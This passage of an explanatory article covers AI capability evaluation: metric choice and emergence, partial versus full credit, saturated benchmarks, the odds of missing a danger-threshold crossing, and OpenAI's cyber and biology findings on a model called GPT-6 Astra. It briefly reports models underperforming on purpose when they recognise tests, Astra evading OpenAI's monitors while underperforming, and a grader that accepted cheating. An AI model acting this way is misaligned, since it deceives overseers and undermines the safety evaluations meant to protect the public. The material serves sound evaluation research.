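They tested this on four models of the GPT-3 family that multiplied and added whole numbers. When they replaced exact match with a count of the changes needed to correct the answer, the sudden gains became smooth. With more test questions, the smaller models scored above chance even on exact match. More than 92 per cent of the emergent abilities that others had reported on BIG-Bench, a large collection of language tasks, appeared under one of two all-or-nothing metrics.

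Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, replied with results from more than 30 models they had trained. On two sets of exam questions, accuracy stayed at the level of guessing until the training loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, fell below about 2.2. A continuous measure, the probability the models assigned to the correct answer, showed the same threshold. Another, the Brier score, improved before the threshold, but Du and colleagues argue that such an improvement does not always mean the model has become better at the task.

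*Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) found that separate training runs fell into two distinct clusters, successful and unsuccessful, even under a continuous metric. By contrast, the survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) reports a re-analysis of several thousand models on twelve benchmarks that found no sharp transitions. The choice of metric can create jumps, but some jumps seem to remain when researchers change the metric.

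These studies compare models that differ in training, but the arithmetic of p⁵ also applies when elicitation raises p. Under exact match, a prompt that raises the chance of getting each digit right from 0.5 to 0.7 could look like a small gain, and a later one that raises it from 0.7 to 0.9 like a breakthrough. The marked process would then record growing gains even though the chance per digit rose by 0.2 each time.

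### Partial and full credit

Some recent benchmarks report two scores for the same runs, which shows how much the metric matters. *AgentTime* (2026) lists four tests of AI agents that have both a partial-credit score and a stricter full pass. *RSIAgent* (2026) defines the partial score as the average of the task scores s_i, each between 0 and 1, and the full-credit score as the share of tasks with s_i = 1.

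One of the four, *OSWorld 2.0* (June 2026 release), consists of 108 office and professional tasks on a computer, such as filing an expense claim. A typical task takes a person about 1.6 hours. After the agent finishes, the graders check an average of 27 separate conditions per task.

| Model | Actions per step | Full credit | Partial credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | One | 18.5% | 49.3% |
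| Claude Opus 4.8 | Several | 20.6% | 54.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | One | 13.9% | 49.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Several | 18.2% | 48.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | Several | 13.0% | 49.5% |

Letting the model take several actions per step, a small elicitation change, raised Claude Opus 4.7's full-credit score by 4.3 points but lowered its partial-credit score by 0.2 points, so it is a new best only under full credit. Claude Opus 4.8 gained more in partial credit than in full credit. The 4.3 points amount to fewer than five tasks, so chance may explain part of the difference.

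The metrics also rank models differently. GPT-5.5 is slightly ahead of the batched Claude Opus 4.7 in partial credit but five points behind in full credit. In *Qwen-CUA* (2026), by contrast, the larger of two models led on both metrics, by 2.7 points in full credit and 4.9 in partial credit.

*OSWorld 2.0* concludes that extra computation raises partial credit but not completion, though its numbers do not clearly show this. The best Claude Opus 4.8 configuration wrote about 224,000 tokens per task, compared with about 37,000 for GPT-5.5, and scored five points higher in partial credit and nearly eight points higher in full credit. Because these are different models, the comparison does not isolate the effect of computation.

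Researchers cannot use the p⁵ argument to convert one score into the other. If an agent met each of 27 conditions independently with probability 0.55, it would complete about one task in ten million, while Claude Opus 4.8 completed one in five. Its successes are concentrated in some tasks, and it earned an average of about 43 per cent of the credit on the tasks it did not complete.

Partial credit gives a growth model more information, because it records progress on unfinished tasks. But somebody has to decide how much each condition counts, and a different weighting would give a different curve. Partial credit can also overstate what a user would get. None of the models that the paper compares completed any of the longest tasks, which take people more than 163 minutes, although partial scores stayed high.

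### After a benchmark saturates

Once every configuration solves every task, the score cannot rise on any scale, and the log-odds are infinite. Evaluators usually switch to a harder benchmark. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026), by researchers at LASR Labs, the UK AI Security Institute and elsewhere, tests whether the transcripts of solved tasks still contain information about ability.

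The researchers went back through older models and benchmarks and called a task saturated if the three best models of the previous half-year had all solved it. They then used only correct solutions to saturated tasks to predict how well newer models would do on the harder ones. In the best method, a language model compared two transcripts at a time and judged which showed more ability. Its prediction error was about a fifth that of a baseline that gave every new model the average ability of the earlier ones.

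This suggests a way to compare two configurations that both score 100 per cent, but the study compared models, not elicitation methods. The predictions also failed on a new kind of model. Judgements calibrated on late-2024 models underestimated the first reasoning models of early 2025, which work through a problem at length before answering. A new elicitation technique could cause the same failure if it gets a model to solve problems in ways absent from the earlier transcripts.

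## Treating the crossing of a danger threshold as the event

A safety evaluator may care only about the first demonstration that a model can do a defined dangerous thing. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets out the company's rules for handling dangerous capabilities. OpenAI does not deploy a model that reaches the High level until safeguards sufficiently minimise the risks. If a model reaches the Critical level, the company requires such safeguards during development too. Under these rules, even a ten-point gain changes nothing unless it brings the model to one of these levels, which a one-point gain could do.

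If the event is the crossing of a danger threshold, there can be at most one event, so a growth model has nothing to fit. Before the crossing, both halves of the record contain zero events, and after it no more can occur. Evaluators instead want to know how likely it is that the model can already do the dangerous thing even though nobody has seen it do so.

### Soft failures

Hardware engineers have a name for an event of this kind. Yu and Fuh (2010) contrast a soft failure, in which a chosen measurement reaches a set level, with a hard failure, in which the product stops working altogether. A tyre with too little tread still rolls, but it has failed in the soft sense. Clark and colleagues define the failure time as

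T = min{t : D(t) ≥ D₀}

where D₀ is the threshold and D(t) is again the path of the wear, or the score in elicitation.

The same path can give very different failure times, depending on the threshold. *Experimental Designs for Accelerated Degradation Tests Based on Linear Mixed Effects Models* (2021) gives the median failure time for a straight path as the threshold minus the starting value, divided by the slope. If a score rises by one task per round, raising the threshold by one task delays the event by one round. If the score follows a curve with a ceiling, the delay for each extra task grows as the threshold nears the ceiling. The curve used in the next table, fitted to the score points of the invented record, levels off at 38.4 tasks.

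| Threshold (tasks out of 60) | Rounds needed, straight line | Rounds needed, curve with a ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 20 | 15 |
| 35 | 25 | 26 |
| 38 | 28 | 50 |
| 39 | 29 | Never |

When a danger threshold is close to the highest score that elicitation can reach, a single task can decide whether the model ever crosses it, though hardly anyone could say that solving 38 tasks is dangerous and solving 37 is not.

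*Experimental Designs* applies the threshold to the average path rather than to single measurements, which contain error. Evaluators who apply it to the best-so-far score will record some crossings that are due only to luck. A single run of the coin-toss configuration reaches 60 out of 100 about 3 per cent of the time, but at least one of 20 runs does so about 44 per cent of the time. Luck matters less when the event is a working program for breaking into a computer, because an intruder needs only one success.

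### The chance of missing a crossing

Evaluators can also miss a real crossing. *Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2024) assumes that tests can be ranked on a single scale by the severity of the danger they detect. The evaluators' estimate is the highest level any test has demonstrated. The model always fails tests above its true level, so the estimate can be too low but never too high.

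How far it falls short depends on the test sensitivity r(u), the rate at which tests at severity u detect a danger that is there. In a thin slice of the scale, of width du, the tests succeed with probability r(u)du. The estimate stays below level y only if the tests fail in every slice from y up to the true level Y. Multiplying all those chances of failure gives

P(estimate below y) = exp(−∫ r(u) du), with the integral running from y to Y

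The same reasoning gives the probability e^(−bt), in the Goel-Okumoto model, that a fault is still hidden after test time t. Here, distance along the severity scale replaces test time.

If r is 0.5 per unit everywhere and the danger threshold lies 2 units below the model's true level, the integral is 0.5 × 2 = 1. The probability of missing the crossing is then e^(−1), or about 0.37. In more than a third of such evaluations, the model would wrongly appear to be below the threshold.

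| Distance of true level above threshold | r = 0.25 | r = 0.5 | r = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 unit | 0.78 | 0.61 | 0.37 |
| 2 units | 0.61 | 0.37 | 0.14 |
| 4 units | 0.37 | 0.14 | 0.02 |
| 6 units | 0.22 | 0.05 | 0.002 |

With constant sensitivity, the estimate falls short of the true level by about 1/r on average, which is 2 units when r is 0.5. Evaluators could allow for this by setting the alarm below the level they fear. For a model exactly at that level, an alarm set 2 units lower would still fail to go off 37 per cent of the time, and reducing that to 5 per cent would take a margin of 6 units.

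Only tests between the threshold and the true level help to detect a crossing. In one simulation by Bova and colleagues, the threshold is 5 on a scale of 10, and the weaker of two test suites misses the crossing just under 10 per cent of the time once the true level has reached 10. If the sensitivity of that suite's tests above level 6 drops to 0.1, perhaps because harder tests were too expensive to write, the chance of a miss rises to 40 per cent. Moving the threshold up into this poorly tested range raises the chance above 80 per cent.

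Bova and colleagues advise against devoting all testing effort to levels at and above the threshold, because evaluators would then see no trend as successive models approached it and would have little time to prepare.

### What the formula leaves out

Nobody knows r for a real set of tests. Bova and colleagues examined METR's software tests and another group's tests for scheming, in which a model pursues its own goals by deception. The results of both are success rates, and Bova and colleagues found no way to convert these into a sensitivity per unit of severity. It is also unclear what one unit of severity would be.

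The formula also contains no elicitation effort. The only effort Bova and colleagues model is the work of building tests, and they assume that similar resources buy a similar sensitivity at every level. One could extend the formula by letting sensitivity grow in proportion to elicitation effort E, so that r = cE. If the true level is d units above the threshold, the chance of detecting the crossing is then

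1 − e^(−cdE)

This is the Goel-Okumoto curve with a total of one event and a discovery rate of cd, so enough effort would make detection almost certain. But if sensitivity levels off at 0.5 because the evaluators run out of ideas, they will miss a crossing 2 units deep 37 per cent of the time, however much more effort they put in. A record with no crossing is consistent with sensitivity either rising with effort or levelling off.

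The calculation also assumes that failures at different levels are independent, but one missing tool could make every test fail. If the evaluators' methods are equally likely to suit the model (r = 1) or not work at all (r = 0), the average sensitivity is still 0.5, but the chance of missing a crossing 2 units deep rises from 37 to 57 per cent.

Bova and colleagues ignore false positives for simplicity, although a checker that accepts cheating, as in the GPT-5.6 Sol evaluation, would produce them. They do discuss models that underperform on purpose when they recognise a test, which would lower r for the most capable models. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that when testers pushed Astra to evade OpenAI's monitors, it could underperform without the monitors noticing.

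### No crossing in n runs

Evaluators who can't measure sensitivity can at least count their failed attempts. Suppose that n comparable runs produce no crossing, and let p be the probability that a single run produces one. The chance of seeing none is (1 − p)^n. Setting this to 5 per cent and solving for p gives the largest value that the record leaves plausible:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The 3 in the approximation 3/n is 2.996 rounded up, and −2.996 is the natural logarithm of 0.05. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues recommend the approximation to surgeons who have not yet had a particular complication, provided n is above 30 (*Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, 1995). With 30 runs, the exact bound is 9.5 per cent and the approximation gives 10. With 300 runs, both give about 1 per cent.

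The usual confidence interval is useless after zero successes, as Winkler, Smith and Fryback note in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*. Its width depends on the observed success rate, so the width is zero. Good's method also estimates a zero chance of a new discovery when no run has found anything.

If the upper bound is 1 per cent per run, the true rate could be 1 per cent, and an attacker who made 100 attempts would then have a 63 per cent chance of at least one success. After n runs without a crossing, if the true rate equals the upper bound, the chance of at least one crossing in another n runs is 95 per cent. Evaluators therefore need far more runs than they expect attackers to make.

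The runs also have to be independent. If 300 runs consist of 30 attempts at each of ten tasks, and the correlation ρ between attempts at the same task is 0.5, the set is equivalent to about 19 independent runs by Bay and Yearick's formula. The bound for tasks of that kind in general would then be roughly 15 per cent.

Like the estimates of unsolved tasks, the bound applies only to methods the evaluators have tried, so 300 failures without a command line do not bound the success rate with one.

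OpenAI's tests of GPT-6 Astra produced both a zero and a success on similar questions. Irregular, a company that tests AI systems for offensive hacking skills, saw no successful attack on fully hardened targets, and Astra solved none of the seven challenges in Irregular's hardest category. If those seven were comparable trials, the exact upper bound on Astra's success rate would be 35 per cent. OpenAI's own experts gave Astra the source code of a widely used browser, web access, the highest reasoning setting and up to 64 subagents. Astra produced a working attack after 29 hours, so a 24-hour limit would have made this result a zero too.

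The two sets of tests used different targets as well as different methods, and Irregular's environment had no public internet access, so it is impossible to tell which difference mattered.

### From "cannot rule out" to "meets"

A model reaches OpenAI's Critical level for cybersecurity by meeting either of two conditions, neither of which includes a score. The first is that it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in "many hardened real-world critical systems" without human intervention. The second is that it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets from start to finish, given only a general goal.

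The company reached its finding on Astra in stages:

- On 7 August 2026, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI announced that it "cannot rule out" the Critical level.
- On 18 August, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), it cited preliminary evidence that Astra "may meet" the threshold.
- On 1 September, in *Path to Astra* (2026), it concluded that Astra does meet it, after gathering more evidence.

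Most of that evidence was graded. On ExploitBench, which asks a model to turn known flaws in a browser component into attacks, Astra scored 100 per cent. OpenAI suspected that the model had seen some of the flaws in training. In one task, Astra could not exploit the flaw it had been given, so it recalled and used a different published one. OpenAI therefore built a second test from 20 newer flaws. Astra did much better on it than GPT-5.6 Sol and discovered two previously unknown flaws. Astra also broke into 10 of 22 targets in a new internal test, compared with one for GPT-5.6 Sol, and solved 86 of Irregular's 226 challenges in real software and hardware, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol.

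The improvement is large, but it is unclear whether 10 out of 22 crosses a threshold worded in terms of "many" systems. The expert-led tests come closest to matching that wording, but even there the date of the event depends on which result the rule counts. Astra broke into a browser after 29 hours, but that browser lacked some of the protections of the released version. The experts asked Astra to adapt its attack to the official release, and it succeeded 12 hours later. In a separate test, it started from an ordinary user's account and took full control of a hardened operating system within 12 hours.

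A strict reader could object that one browser and one operating system are not many, or that asking the model to adapt its attack was a human intervention. A cautious reader could say the first browser attack was already enough to cross the threshold. OpenAI based its conclusion on the investigation as a whole, so there is no single run at which the threshold was crossed.

"Cannot rule out" and "meets" also define different events. "Meets" requires a demonstration, while "cannot rule out" requires only that the evaluators are no longer confident the model is below the threshold, which normally happens sooner. The difference had practical effects. On 7 August, OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not meet its stricter security controls, more than three weeks before the positive finding. Acting on "cannot rule out" resembles what Bova and colleagues call setting the alarm below the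 feared level. Somebody still has to decide how much doubt is too much, because no number of failed runs brings the bound on p down to zero.

In biology, OpenAI starts from numerical thresholds on four tests. The tests indicate whether a model has reached the High level, meaning it could help a novice create a known biological threat. For three of them, the threshold is the score of an expert who outperforms 80 per cent of the experts tested. For the multiple-choice test of hands-on knowledge, it is the score obtained by taking the experts' most common answer to each question.

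| Test | Threshold | Astra's score | Score with refusals counted as successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting, with images | 31% | 55.8% | 63.1% |
| Errors in published laboratory protocols | 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% |
| Hands-on knowledge, multiple choice | 80% | 63.3% | 90.0% |
| Errors in unpublished laboratory protocols | 36.4% | 48.4% | 63.5% |

Astra exceeded two of the four thresholds on its raw scores and three when refusals were counted as successes. On the hands-on test, it answered 38 of the 60 questions correctly and in effect declined 16. It would have reached the threshold by answering ten of those 16 correctly, but the refusals don't show whether it could have. OpenAI used the higher scores as a conservative upper bound and treated Astra as High because those scores exceeded three of the four thresholds.

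For the Critical level in biology, OpenAI used four tests with new or provisional thresholds, and Astra crossed none of them. Astra came closest on a test of predicting how well altered shells of AAV, a virus that researchers engineer to carry genes, will package DNA. It scored 0.528 against a threshold of 0.600, which OpenAI calls preliminary. GPT-5.6 Sol had scored 0.529. If OpenAI had set the threshold at 0.5, GPT-5.6 Sol or an earlier model would already have crossed it.
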